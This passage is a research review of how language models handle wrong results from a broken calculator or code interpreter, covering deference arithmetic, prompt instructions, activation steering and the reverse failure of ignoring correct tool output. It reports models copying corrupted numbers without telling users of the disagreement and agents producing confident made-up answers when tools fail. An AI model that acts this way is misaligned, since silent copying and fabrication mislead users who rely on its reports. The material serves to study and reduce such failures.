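Sun and colleagues conclude that language models tend to overtrust tools. Yang and colleagues use a stricter definition, counting copying as overreliance only if the model could have solved the problem itself. Even this definition is disputable, because a model that usually solves a problem may still do better by using the answer from a calculator that is almost never wrong.

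A model may also copy the tool's number for reasons that have little to do with trust. The setting may seem to require it, the number may be the last one in the text, or the model, already given an answer, may not do the calculation that would have revealed the error.

### When deferring makes sense

Suppose a model gets 7% of problems wrong without a tool, roughly the rate for GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and Muse Glimmer in the 2026 test. It works out an answer, and the calculator returns a different one. From the model's point of view, which answer is more likely to be wrong depends on how often it expects the calculator to fail.

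Let m be the model's error rate and t the error rate it expects of the tool. The chance that the tool is at fault when the two disagree is

t(1 − m) ÷ [t(1 − m) + m(1 − t)]

Here t(1 − m) is the share of problems on which only the tool is wrong, and m(1 − t) is the share on which only the model is wrong. The table shows the results for 100,000 problems with m at 7%.

| Expected tool error rate | Only the tool is wrong | Only the model is wrong | Chance that the tool is at fault |
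|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93 | 6,993 | 1.3% |
| 1% | 930 | 6,930 | 12% |
| 7% | 6,510 | 6,510 | 50% |
| 20% | 18,600 | 5,600 | 77% |

When the tool's expected error rate is lower than the model's own, the model should use the tool's answer, even for a problem it normally solves correctly.

The calculation assumes that the model and the tool make mistakes independently, and it ignores problems that both get wrong. Even at a tool error rate of 20%, including those problems raises the chance that the tool is wrong only from 77% to 78%. The mistakes may not be independent when a model misreads a problem, because its code will contain the same mistake, but then the two wrong answers usually agree, so the model doesn't have to choose between them.

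In ordinary use, a code interpreter probably returns a wrong result for correct code less than 0.1% of the time. A model that always accepted the interpreter's result would therefore do very well in practice, but it would fail every problem in the experiment.

Running the code again can make deferring to the tool look even more reasonable. If a tool fails at random 20% of the time, two runs both fail only 4% of the time. Two identical results would therefore lower the chance that the tool is at fault from 77% to 45% or less. This inference is wrong in the 2026 test because the corruption factor is fixed, but the prompt doesn't include that information.

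### What deferring leaves unexplained

The 7% error rate applies to complete calculations, rounded to three decimals. A model can reject a negative result for a power of a positive number just by applying the rule that such powers are positive, which a competent model should rarely get wrong. Suppose it misapplies the rule once in 10,000 cases, and its estimate of the tool's failure rate is one in 1,000. By the same formula, there is then a 91% chance that the tool is at fault when the result is negative.

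A similar argument applies to many P2 errors, because a rough estimate of a sum or product is rarely wrong by a factor of eleven. The argument is weaker for large powers, because estimates of them are less reliable.

About a fifth of the wrong numbers that models copied under P1 had the wrong sign. Most of the rest had the kind of error that a model might reasonably attribute to its own arithmetic, although some were off by almost a factor of two. Much of the copying under P1 could therefore be reasonable deference to the tool, but that is a poor justification for models such as GPT-5.4-nano, which copied more than half of the P2 results.

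GPT-5.4-mini copied the tool's wrong answers more often for logarithms than for powers, although it found powers harder. Without the tool, it apparently solved every logarithm in at least two of three attempts, yet it copied 98.7% of the wrong logarithms and only 49.3% of the wrong powers. A model that weighed its own reliability against the tool's should copy more on the problems it finds harder. One reason for the difference may be that logarithms can be negative, so a wrong sign is less conspicuous in a logarithm than in a power. That would mean the model responds more to obvious absurdity than to its own chance of being right.

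Models with the same error rate should also behave alike unless their estimates of the tool's error rate differ. Muse Glimmer and GPT-5.4-nano both fail on about 7% of problems, but Muse Glimmer has the lowest adoption rate under P1 and GPT-5.4-nano has the highest. Reasonable deference can explain this difference only if GPT-5.4-nano's estimate of the interpreter's failure rate is below 7% and Muse Glimmer's is above it. Neither study measured these estimates, and without measurements the account can fit almost any adoption rate.

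Some indirect evidence comes from web search. Yang and colleagues attached reliability scores to corrupted search results and told six models to consider them. The models copied the planted answer 71.5% of the time when the score was 0.10 and 73.7% when it was 0.95. If the models had relied on the results according to their scores, the difference should have been much larger, at least on questions they could answer from memory. Models might give more weight to reliability scores for a calculator, but nobody has tested this.

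Even when a model reasonably defers to the calculator, it should tell the user that its own calculation gave a different number. This takes one sentence and lets the user decide. The model would usually be reporting its own mistake, and frequent remarks of this kind would be tiresome, but for a negative power the remark would almost always point to a real fault. The models in the 2026 test almost never told the user about the disagreement.

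### The same number without a tool call

Six of the models almost stopped copying when the corrupted number came from the user or appeared under a context heading. The table gives each model's P1 adoption rates in percent.

| Model | Tool call | Stated by the user | Under a context heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 52.2 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 20.4 | 1.7 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
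| GPT-5.4-nano | 60.4 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 54.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Muse Glimmer | 4.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Mean | 40.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

On problems they could solve without help, the models copied the wrong number an average of 39.4% of the time when it came from the tool, 0.2% when the user stated it, and 1.5% when it appeared under the context heading. Qwen3-30B copied 6.3% of the user's numbers overall but none on problems it could solve, so it relied on the user only when it couldn't do the calculation itself, as a model should.

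The six models seem to have made good use of correct numbers in the user's message while rejecting nearly all the wrong ones. When the stated number was correct, their accuracy was roughly 97%, about three points lower than with a working tool. Without any help, they average 86%. Perhaps a rough calculation was enough to confirm a number they could not have worked out to the third decimal.

The comparison does not show that the tool call itself made the difference, because several things changed together:

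- In the tool condition, the model could leave the calculation to the interpreter. In the other two, it had only its own arithmetic and the stated number.
- The instructions may have differed too. The study's protocol doesn't specify which system message accompanied the stated numbers. If it was the one from the runs without a tool, which asks the model to solve the problem itself, the prompt practically told the models to disregard them.
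- In the tool loop, the number arrives as the reply to code that the model has just written. In the other versions, it arrives together with the question, before the model has done anything.

For web search, the same six models copied 75.4% of the planted answers through a tool call, 77.4% when the user supplied the search results and 82.7% under a context heading. For summaries written by a second language model, the three rates were 39.0%, 36.7% and 37.4%. If models gave special authority to anything a tool returns, copying should have dropped for these two tools as well when their output arrived outside a tool call. Gemma-4-31B even copied more often from search results when the user supplied them (83.7%) than when a tool call returned them (66.0%).

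Without the interpreter, the model can still do arithmetic in text, but without search it cannot find out recent news. The sharp drop for arithmetic alone therefore suggests that whether the model does the calculation matters more than where the number comes from.

The 2024 results seem to contradict this. GPT-3.5 got most of the equations wrong, even though Sun and colleagues gave it the calculator's result as plain text, with no tool to call. But the "Calculator API" heading and the request to refer to the result may be enough to make a model rely on a number without a real tool call. GPT-3.5 is also much weaker than the models in the 2026 test, and the two strongest 2024 models lost little accuracy when the prompts were matched.

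### Repeating the last number

A model could also copy a wrong result without evaluating it, because its answer tends to repeat whichever number came last. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, found this tendency in three small models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters. The models had no tools and solved school-level word problems by writing out their reasoning, then a marker and the final answer.

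Liu took the written reasoning for problems that a model had solved, changed some of the numbers and put the text back as the start of the model's own reply. The model only had to add the answer. The table shows the percentage of these answers that were correct. The rows cover slightly different sets of problems.

| Reasoning before the answer | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
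| None | 10.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Wrong steps, correct final number | 100 | 99.1 | 58.0 |
| Correct steps, wrong final number | 7.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Correct steps, text cut off before the final number | 39.9 | 18.3 | 5.8 |

Qwen and Llama, the two stronger performers in this test, almost always answered correctly when the steps were wrong but the final number was right. When only the final number was wrong, they almost always failed, and gave the planted number in more than 90% of cases. Gemma gave it in 57%.

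The last row is the most relevant to broken calculators. Qwen completed the calculation correctly for 40% of the problems when the final number was removed, but for fewer than 8% when that number was wrong. Most of the problems it solved with the number removed needed only one more operation. So supplying a number can keep a small model from doing a calculation it is able to do.

The wording around the number also matters. Qwen and Llama copied a wrong number in 89% and 88% of cases when the text presented it as the answer, but in 45% and 26% when it stood alone. After the word "Note", the rates were 21% and 34%. Copying therefore depends on whether the number looks like an answer, and a tool's reply to a request for that exact calculation probably looks like one.

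Even so, this can explain only part of the copying in the 2026 test, because the habit was already much weaker in somewhat larger models. When Liu planted a wrong number at the end of the reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B gave that number in 9.5% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 4.5% to 31.7%, depending on the kind of number. The smallest model of stated size in the 2026 test has 12 billion parameters. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length still copied the planted number in 70.6% of cases, but this result comes from a single model.

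The average adoption rate under P1 was about four times as high for results with the right sign as for results with the wrong sign, so the models must have been checking something in most cases. A model that just repeated the last number would copy both equally often. Some of the 2026 models come close to this on logarithms.

The low copying rates for numbers in the user's message are weaker evidence against the habit than they seem, because the model can calculate in text after reading the number. The last number before its answer may then be its own. In the tool loop, when a model answers straight after the tool's reply, the last number before its answer is the corrupted one.

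The same mechanism could explain cases where Qwen3-30B-Think mentions the correct value in its reasoning and then submits the tool's number. Yang and colleagues recorded whether the correct value appeared in the reasoning, but not whether it came before or after the last mention of the wrong one. They could check the order in their saved transcripts without any new runs.

### Leaving the work to the tool

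The remaining explanation is that access to a tool changes how a model works on a problem, so that it never produces a number that could conflict with the tool's. *From Proof to Program* offers evidence of such a change. The study tested seven models, including GPT-5, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, on 1,000 competition math problems, both with and without a code interpreter. Code is useful for these problems but not sufficient to solve them. In one example, a model with the interpreter searches for the minimum of an expression by trying values, while the model without it derives the minimum step by step.

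With the interpreter, average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3%. The gain was largest for o4-mini, at 19.3 points, while GPT-4.1-mini did slightly worse. Among correct solutions, however, the written reasoning was on average a little poorer with the tool:

- The solutions left out 48.8% of the steps in a reference solution, compared with 46.2% without the tool.
- GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred the solution written without the tool in 52.4% of comparisons.
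- A model trained to grade individual steps gave an average score of 71.1 with the tool and 76.7 without it.

Arithmetic mistakes became rarer with the interpreter, but for nearly all models, unjustified steps, unsupported assumptions and unsuitable methods became more common. As the number of tool calls rose, the reasoning also got worse relative to the version without a tool. Harder problems probably need more calls, so this trend doesn't prove that the calls caused the decline.

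These averages are small, and the models differ. The judge preferred the solutions with the tool in 58.6% of comparisons for Claude Opus 4 and in about half for o4-mini. People examined 70 solutions that the automatic measures had marked as suspicious and found code replacing reasoning in 54.3% of them. The rate among all solutions must be lower, because these 70 were selected as likely cases.

The interpreter in *From Proof to Program* always worked correctly, so the study can't show what models do with wrong results. It does make it plausible that a model with an interpreter does less of the derivation itself. For a single logarithm, the derivation is the whole calculation, so a model that leaves it to the tool can check 7.751 only against a rough sense of how large the answer should be.

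Leaving the arithmetic to the tool also makes sense given the numbers used earlier. If the tool fails once in 1,000 problems, recalculating every result could correct at most one answer in 1,000, while a model that errs 7% of the time would see about 70 false alarms. The weakness of this policy is that the model skips easy checks, such as counting minus signs, along with laborious ones.

This explanation fits the sharp drop when the interpreter was absent. It also fits the finding that models copied wrong sums, which they can redo in a line, much less often than wrong logarithms. The thinking versions of the two Qwen models, which do more of their work in text, also copied fewer P1 results than the ordinary versions. But this can't explain all the copying. Qwen3-30B-Think's reasoning contained the correct value in 73% of the runs where it copied the tool's result, so in most of those runs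 the model had presumably done the calculation and still gave the tool's answer.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Many models copied numbers they were able to reject, so a lack of arithmetic ability is not the main cause of the copying. A general deference to anything a tool returns doesn't explain it either, since delivery through a tool made almost no difference for summaries and slightly reduced copying for search.

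A model that weighs the tool's reliability is harder to distinguish from one that never does the calculation or one that repeats the last number, because all three would copy many plausible results. They should react differently to small changes in the 2026 test, as the table sets out.

| Change to the test | If the model weighs reliability | If it never does the calculation | If it repeats the last number |
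|---|---|---|---|
| The model has to write down its own answer before it calls the tool | Copying stays high | Copying falls sharply | Copying stays high |
| The prompt states how often the tool fails, with rates from 0.1% to 50% | Copying falls once the stated rate passes the model's own error rate | Little change, unless the warning prompts a calculation | Little change |
| The tool's reply ends with an unrelated number | Little change | Little change | The unrelated number often becomes the answer |

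The first change would probably be the most informative, because every model would have its own answer to compare with the tool's. Researchers could then count how often a model abandons a correct answer it has already written down, instead of inferring from separate runs that it could have found one. The prompt would have to ask for the model's own answer without hinting that the tool is unreliable, or it would also warn the model.

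To test the influence of the setting separately, researchers could keep the interpreter available and the system message unchanged, and put the wrong number either in the user's message or in the tool's reply. If copying stayed near 2% for the user's number even though the model could call the interpreter, the source of the number would matter. The interpreter would have to return the same wrong number in both conditions, or stop working after the first call, so that it didn't supply the right answer in only one of them.

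## Warnings, checklists and other ways to make models check

Adding a sentence or two to the prompt can greatly reduce the harm from a broken calculator, but the effect differs between models. In 2024, a short warning greatly improved GPT-3.5's accuracy under one prompt but did not improve Command-R's under another. In 2026, the best of three instructions reduced the average rate at which models copied wrong answers by about a quarter. Researchers have also tried changing models' activations directly, with mixed results. All these remedies could also make a model reject correct answers.

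### The 2024 hints

Sun and colleagues compared their original prompt, which gave no hint that the calculator could fail, with three others:

- The disclaimer says that the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers" and asks the model to verify the output.
- The confidence prompt contains the disclaimer and a score between 0 and 1 for the calculator's result.
- The checklist asks whether the sign, the magnitude, the last digit and all the digits are correct.

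They tried each version with the basic prompt, with a request to reason step by step (chain of thought), and with that request plus worked examples. The table gives the percentage of equations each model answered correctly with a broken calculator.

| Model and prompt | No hint | Disclaimer | Confidence score | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, basic | 23 | 53 | 44 | 46 |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 46 | 81 | 79 | 80 |
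| GPT-3.5, with examples | 87 | 89 | 86 | 84 |
| GPT-4, basic | 76 | 82 | 85 | 85 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 86 | 89 | 89 | 91 |
| GPT-4, with examples | 90 | 91 | 88 | 89 |
| Command-R, basic | 16 | 14 | 16 | 14 |
| Command-R, step by step | 29 | 42 | 44 | 47 |
| Command-R, with examples | 11 | 23 | 53 | 46 |
| Command-R+, basic | 57 | 76 | 79 | 81 |
| Command-R+, step by step | 60 | 84 | 82 | 76 |
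| Command-R+, with examples | 71 | 82 | 86 | 78 |
| Gemini-1.5, basic | 84 | 90 | 76 | 87 |
| Gemini-1.5, step by step | 93 | 95 | 95 | 90 |
| Gemini-1.5, with examples | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 |

With the disclaimer and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 came within five points of its best score without a calculator. Worked examples alone helped it at least as much, and adding the disclaimer to them raised the score by only two points.

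No hint helped Command-R under the basic prompt, even though it could solve 34% of the equations when asked directly, without a tool. The hints did help when it reasoned step by step, but its best score with a broken calculator, 53%, was still ten points below its best without a calculator.

GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5 had less room to improve. Many of the smaller differences in the table mean little, because with 300 equations a gap of about five points between two prompts could be due to chance.

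The disclaimer gives the model both a reason to expect more tool failures, which should make it defer less, and an instruction to check. The experiment can't show which of the two made the difference.

#### Hints that contained part of the answer

Two of the hints used information that no ordinary user would have. The researchers computed the confidence score from the true answer using string-edit distance, as in the accept-or-reject task. They based the checklist on the kinds of fault they had planted.

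The leaked information helped less than one might expect. The confidence prompt adds a score to the disclaimer, and accuracy was higher with the score than with the disclaimer alone in six of the 15 rows, lower in six and the same in three. The clearest exception was Command-R with worked examples, whose accuracy rose from 23% with the disclaimer to 53% with the score. The checklist beat the disclaimer in five rows and did worse in eight.

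Sun and colleagues also tested confidence scores that did not depend on the true answer. In a simulated household, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 had to accept or reject the output of two robot tools, an action planner and an object detector. The planner's confidence score was its success rate over the past five actions, while the detector generated its own scores. They measured performance with F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Compared with the prompt without a hint, adding the confidence scores lowered F1 in seven of eight comparisons and raised it by one point in the eighth.

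A checklist of common planner failures did help there. It raised Gemini-1.5's score from 49 to 63 under the basic prompt, but by only one point with step-by-step reasoning.

The published results for the equation task cover only the broken calculator, so they don't show whether the hints made models reject correct results. In the accept-or-reject task, hints made the smaller models more likely to reject correct outputs. Sun and colleagues suggest having the model first work out its own answer and then compare it with the tool's output in a separate call, but they did not test this.

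### The 2026 instructions

Yang and colleagues tested three instructions with the code interpreter, none of which used the true answer or the planted fault. They added each one to the original prompt, which they call PLAIN and which still told the model to use the tool:

- COMPARE tells the model to compare the interpreter's result with its prior knowledge, the constraints of the task and any result it can derive itself, and to base its answer on that comparison.
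- VERIFY applies if the result conflicts with any of these. It tells the model to make one substantially different check and not to repeat the original code.
- DISCLOSE applies if the evidence is inconsistent when the model answers. It tells the model to give the user the competing values and the basis for each, and to say which one it uses and why.

The table gives adoption rates under P1, in percent.

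| Model | PLAIN | COMPARE | VERIFY | DISCLOSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 52.2 | 42.7 | 43.0 | 43.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 20.4 | 21.0 | 20.7 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.8 | 23.7 | 41.3 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 60.4 | 53.3 | 31.3 | 60.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 54.6 | 40.7 | 40.3 | 58.0 |
| Muse Glimmer | 4.9 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Mean | 40.2 | 31.2 | 30.4 | 38.6 |

COMPARE and VERIFY worked about equally well on average. COMPARE reduced copying by 9.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 10.6) and VERIFY by 9.8 (8.0 to 11.5). DISCLOSE reduced it by only 1.6 points, which is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

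The effect of each instruction differed widely between models. COMPARE reduced GPT-5.4-mini's copying by 25.1 points, while VERIFY reduced it by only 7.4. For GPT-5.4-nano, COMPARE reduced copying by 7.1 points and VERIFY by 29.1. A developer who chose the better instruction for one of these models would lose most of the benefit by using it with the other.

One possible reason is that VERIFY depends on the model noticing a conflict, while COMPARE calls for a comparison in every case. When GPT-5.4-mini copied the wrong number, its reasoning summaries rarely mentioned a conflict, so VERIFY may rarely have applied. But VERIFY nearly halved copying by GPT-5.4-nano, whose summaries also seem to mention too few conflicts to explain that drop.

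Gemma-4-31B hardly changed under any instruction. It already rejected every result with a reversed sign, so the wrong results it still copied were the more plausible ones. Muse Glimmer copied so few wrong results to begin with that it had little room to improve.

The instructions also helped more with some operations than others. Under VERIFY, the six models' average adoption rate fell from 21.6% to 8.0% for sums, but only from 66.6% to 58.7% for logarithms and from 44.7% to 41.3% for powers. COMPARE lowered the logarithm rate somewhat further, to 53.0%. This pattern fits the idea that models catch errors mainly by redoing the calculation, which an instruction cannot make easier.

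Unlike the other two, DISCLOSE is meant to make the model tell the user about the conflict. A model can follow it by giving both values and still choose the wrong one, which would be much better for the user than copying the wrong number without comment. Yang and colleagues report how often models copied the wrong number under DISCLOSE, but not how often they disclosed the conflict, so its main purpose remains untested.

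They also don't report how many answers were correct when the results were corrupted. A model that stops copying may still give a wrong number of its own, as Gemma-4-31B often did in their side experiment, so the fall in copying can have raised accuracy by at most the same amount.

#### The cost when the tool works

When the interpreter returned correct results, average accuracy was 99.8% under PLAIN and between 99.9% and 100% under the three instructions, so the instructions did not make the models noticeably worse at using a working calculator.

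Even a tiny loss could matter, though, because real interpreters are nearly always right. For VERIFY, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on sound results runs from −0.2 to +0.3 points. Suppose VERIFY lowered accuracy on sound results by 0.2 points and raised it on faulty results by 9.8 points, which assumes that every copy it prevented became a correct answer. It would then improve overall accuracy only if the tool returned wrong results more than about 2% of the time. The experiment is too small to show whether the instruction would help or slightly hurt with an interpreter that fails once in 1,000 problems.

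The drawback of making models suspicious was easier to see with other tools. Under COMPARE, average accuracy with correct results fell from 94.2% to 90.9% in web search and from 68.1% to 63.7% with summaries from a second language model. Most of the fall in web search came from Qwen3-30B, which dropped from 90.7% to 71.5%. When search results were corrupted, this model also received the planted answer much less often under COMPARE, which suggests that it skipped some searches and relied on its memory.

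### What makes a check independent

VERIFY forbids the model from just rerunning its code, which would produce the same wrong number again because the corruption factor is fixed.

Writing different code isn't enough either. In the earlier example, the interpreter returns 216 for `12 * 12`. A model could instead add twelve twelves together, or add `12 * 10` and `12 * 2`. Both programs compute 144 correctly, but the interpreter still prints 216. The model has then followed the instruction to change the computation and has two methods that agree on the wrong answer.

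A useful check must give a different result if the tool is faulty. One such check is to work backwards from the answer. In the earlier example, a median P1 fault changes the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5 from 7.047 to 7.751. If 7.751 were right, 2.5 to the power of 7.751 would be 637.1. Its true value is about 1,215, which the faulty interpreter multiplies by 1.1, printing about 1,336. That output is also wrong, but it still shows a problem because it doesn't match 637.1.

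A model can avoid the interpreter by doing the calculation in text. This is practical for sums, where VERIFY had its largest relative effect, but much more work for logarithms. Yang and colleagues do not report which checks the models made, so it is unclear how often the models responded to VERIFY by running new code that could only confirm the error.

Sun and colleagues mention other sources of evidence, such as a second tool that gives a conflicting answer. For a calculator, this could be a different program on a separate system. A second copy of the same program would be less useful because it could have the same bug.

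A developer can also have a second model, called a monitor, check the tool outputs. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested this outside arithmetic, with faults such as truncated database results and denied access to files. Without a monitor, 6% to 26% of the runs with a fault ended in a confident, made-up answer. This typically happened when the model accepted the faulty data as soon as it received them. A monitor that told the model what to correct raised the share of correct recoveries and reduced the made-up answers. With a broken calculator, the monitor would still need its own way to do the arithmetic.

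### Steering the activations

Activation steering changes a model's internal numbers, called activations, while it is writing, so it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. Yang and colleagues tried it on three models, using the difference they had found between the activations after correct results and those after corrupted ones.

They set aside 100 of their 300 arithmetic problems for testing. On the other 200, they recorded the model's activations after the first tool result, once with a correct result and once with a corrupted one. For each problem, they subtracted the activations for the correct result from those for the corrupted one, then averaged the differences over all 200 problems. The average is a list of numbers that gives the direction from the model's typical state after a correct result to its typical state after a corrupted one.

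During the test, the researchers added this direction to the activations in three neighbouring layers, starting at the first tool result. A strength of 1 shifts the activations by the average gap between the two conditions. If the direction represents suspicion, the model should trust the tool less at positive strengths and more at negative ones.

The table shows the outcomes as percentages of the 100 test problems. A strength of 0 means no steering.

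| Model | Strength | Wrong result copied | Right answer despite wrong result | No usable answer, wrong result | Right answer with correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0 | 58 | 23 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.25 | 45 | 29 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 38 | 10 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 28 | 17 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.25 | 25 | 7 | 0 | 99 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1 | 23 | 10 | 10 | 24 |
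| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 46 | 28 | 23 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.25 | 42 | 29 | 27 | 99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1 | 31 | 27 | 41 | 87 |

With weak steering, Qwen3-30B copied 13 fewer wrong results, answered six more problems correctly and lost no accuracy when the tool worked. The gain of six problems out of 100 could be chance. But when steered the other way, at a strength of −0.25, the model copied 86% of the wrong results and answered only 3% of the problems correctly. This supports the idea that the direction affects how much this model relies on the tool.

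At a strength of 1, Qwen3-30B almost stopped copying wrong tool results, but only because it could barely solve the problems at all. Even with a correct tool result, it answered just 10% of them correctly. A low adoption rate can therefore result from a severe loss of ability.

Steering mostly made GPT-OSS-20B give no usable answer instead of copying the tool's. Between strengths 0 and 1, copying fell by 15 points, unusable answers rose by 18 points, and the share of correct answers hardly changed. Steering could not affect the 23 runs in which the model received no tool result.

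Steering had the opposite of the expected effect on Gemma-4-31B's accuracy when the tool's results were corrupted. Positive steering lowered accuracy, while a strength of −0.5, which should have increased the model's trust in the tool, raised it from 17% to 36% and barely changed how often the model copied the corrupted results. In this model, at least, the direction that separates correct from corrupted results does not work as a simple control for trust.

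The 300-token limit per turn may have hidden some of the benefit of steering. Steering requires access to a model's internal activations, so ordinary users of a commercial chatbot cannot apply it.

Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce copying through further training, but they trained and tested the models on web search, not arithmetic.

### Correct results that models ignore

In harder mathematics, some models already trust their tools too little. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied open models trained to mix written reasoning with Python code. They tested the models on mathematics benchmarks, including competition problems, with a Python interpreter that worked correctly.

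In one problem, a model had to find the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9. Its written reasoning gave 18 and its code returned the correct value, 17, but the model answered 18. Xu and colleagues call this failure "Tool Ignored".

A language model examined more than 32,000 solutions. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong ones contained a conflict between the reasoning and the tool's output, and in over half of those conflicts the model that wrote the solution followed its own reasoning. Tool Ignored errors made up at least 15% of all errors for every pairing of the four models and four problem sets in this part of the study. If a model solves 55% of problems, 15% of its errors is about 7% of all problems.

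The judging model assigned this label by deciding whether the code in a wrong solution had returned a correct result. A model could therefore receive the label for misreading the result or making a mistake after using it, as well as for considering the result and dismissing it.

These findings are compatible with the copying in the broken-calculator tests, because the tasks and prompts differ. On a competition problem, the model has to work out what to compute. If its code calculates the wrong thing, even a working interpreter can return a useless number, so some doubt about the result is reasonable. The code for `12 * 12` leaves almost no room for that mistake. One prompt in *When to Trust Tools?* also tells the model that it can choose whether to believe the execution result, while the broken-calculator prompt tells it to use the tool.

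Soni's *ToolFailBench* treats ignored tool results as a separate type of failure, called Result-Ignore. The other types are failing to call a needed tool, making up its output and calling a tool unnecessarily. The test contains 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. When a task requires a tool, the tool returns a value that the model would be unlikely to guess, so the model can succeed only by trusting it. A set of rules and two language models label each run by majority vote.

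In *ToolFailBench* (2026), the best of 19 models used its tools without any of these failures 86.33% of the time. None of the benchmark's five fields is mathematics, and its single-turn format does not test whether a model recovers from an earlier mistake. But it penalises a model for refusing to accept an unexpected value from a tool, the same behaviour that a broken-calculator experiment rewards. Training a model on only one of the two tests could easily make it worse at the other.

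#### Trusting the tool when the code looks sound

Xu and colleagues propose Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration, a remedy that needs no extra training. After the model writes a piece of code, software calculates the geometric mean of the probabilities of the model's most likely choice at each token. If the mean is at least 0.96, the software inserts a sentence telling the model to believe the result. Otherwise, it inserts one telling the model to improve the code or reconsider its reasoning.

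For example, if the model's top choice has a probability of 0.5 at two tokens of a 50-token program and 0.99 at the rest, the geometric mean is 0.963 and the program passes. With three tokens at 0.5, the mean is 0.950 and the model has to think again.

The method raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 4.1 to 7.5 points for each of eight models. ReTool-32B gained the most, rising from 61.7% to 69.2%. Much of that gain came from two competition sets with only a few dozen problems each, where its score rose by about 13 points. On the other three sets, it rose by two to seven points. The share of errors labelled Tool Ignored also fell substantially, although some remained.

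The researchers also varied the threshold. Accuracy fell considerably when they set it so low that the model was always told to trust the tool, and it also fell when the threshold was very high. These models therefore did better when they trusted some results and questioned others, even though the interpreter was sound.

This remedy would probably backfire with a broken calculator, because it measures the model's confidence in its code and never examines the result. A model can write `print(12 * 12)` with almost complete confidence. The software would then prompt it to trust the output, which is 216 in the running example.
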